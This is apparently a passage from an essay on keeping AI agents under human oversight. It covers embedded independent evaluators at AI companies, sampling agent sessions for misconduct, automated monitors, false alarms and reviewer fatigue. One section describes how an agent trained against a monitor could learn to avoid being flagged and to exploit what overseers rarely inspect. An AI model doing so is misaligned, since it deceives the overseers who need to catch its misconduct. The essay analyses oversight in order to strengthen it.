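If ordinary users can't be relied on, a small group of selected professionals might do the most important checking. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope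 and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

People who supervise AI are well protected against highly engaging entertainment, because their employers can select them for motivation, pay them to concentrate, and rotate them when they get tired. Even if half the population couldn't put down their phones, employers should still be able to find enough people for a small team who could.

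But independent assessors still depend on others to act on their findings. The published terms let assessors report a problem but don't mention any power to halt a model. In November METR wrote that an Anthropic risk report from August had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Assessors should make corrections like this, but a correction changes something only if the company, its customers or a government responds. Readers also have to trust METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its own estimate of the speed-up. Anthropic said it did so because the evidence could help other developers move faster.

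Companies have more reason to keep giving assessors access if customers and voters would object to ending it. But if assessors found a serious fault in a popular model, the company might have to withdraw it against the wishes of users who had grown attached to it. The #keep4o protesters mostly wanted more accountability from OpenAI, so some of them might side with the assessors. But they also showed that a small group can delay a withdrawal.

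The assessors also need AI tools. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 sessions a day, ten of which contain serious misconduct, and each of six assessors can read 50. If they pick their 300 sessions at random, their chance of seeing any of the ten is about 3 percent. They need AI tools to choose what they read, so they too can come to rely on a machine that usually works.

### Letting software keep watch

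Automated monitors don't get bored or distracted, so many people expect them to make human attention less important. A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose a monitor at the same company reads all 100,000 daily sessions, flags nine of the ten bad ones and wrongly flags 0.3 percent of the rest. The assessors then have about 309 sessions to read each day, nine of which contain misconduct. They read almost the same amount as before but see nine cases a day instead of about one a month.

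Mitchell and colleagues themselves propose automated checks and "guardian agents" that would alert users when oversight is failing. But they reject the idea that better-behaved AI will soon make human oversight obsolete. They think that systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes, and that laws and safety rules require oversight now. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't show that as many people need to pay attention as before.

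More specifically, an agent could learn what its overseers are unlikely to inspect. Training that penalizes only the misconduct a monitor flags may teach the agent to avoid being flagged. The tenth session in the example would then matter most. Six people reading unflagged sessions at random would need about 330 days, on average, to find one like it. They could test the monitor much faster by giving it sessions with known misconduct and counting how many it flags. This applies the planted-error method to the monitor instead of the reviewer, and it likewise measures only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant.

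The monitor also recreates the problem that Bainbridge described in industrial plants. Only about one alarm in 34 is real, so reviewers may start dismissing alarms quickly. If engineers make the monitor more accurate, reviewers will have even less practice at recognizing what it misses. Somebody also has to decide what counts as misconduct and how many false alarms are acceptable, and a mistake in either decision affects every session the monitor checks.

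Monitoring therefore reduces the number of people who have to pay attention but makes each person's inattention more harmful. If the six assessors divide the alarms equally and two of them have stopped reading carefully, three of the nine real cases each day go to someone who is likely to miss them.
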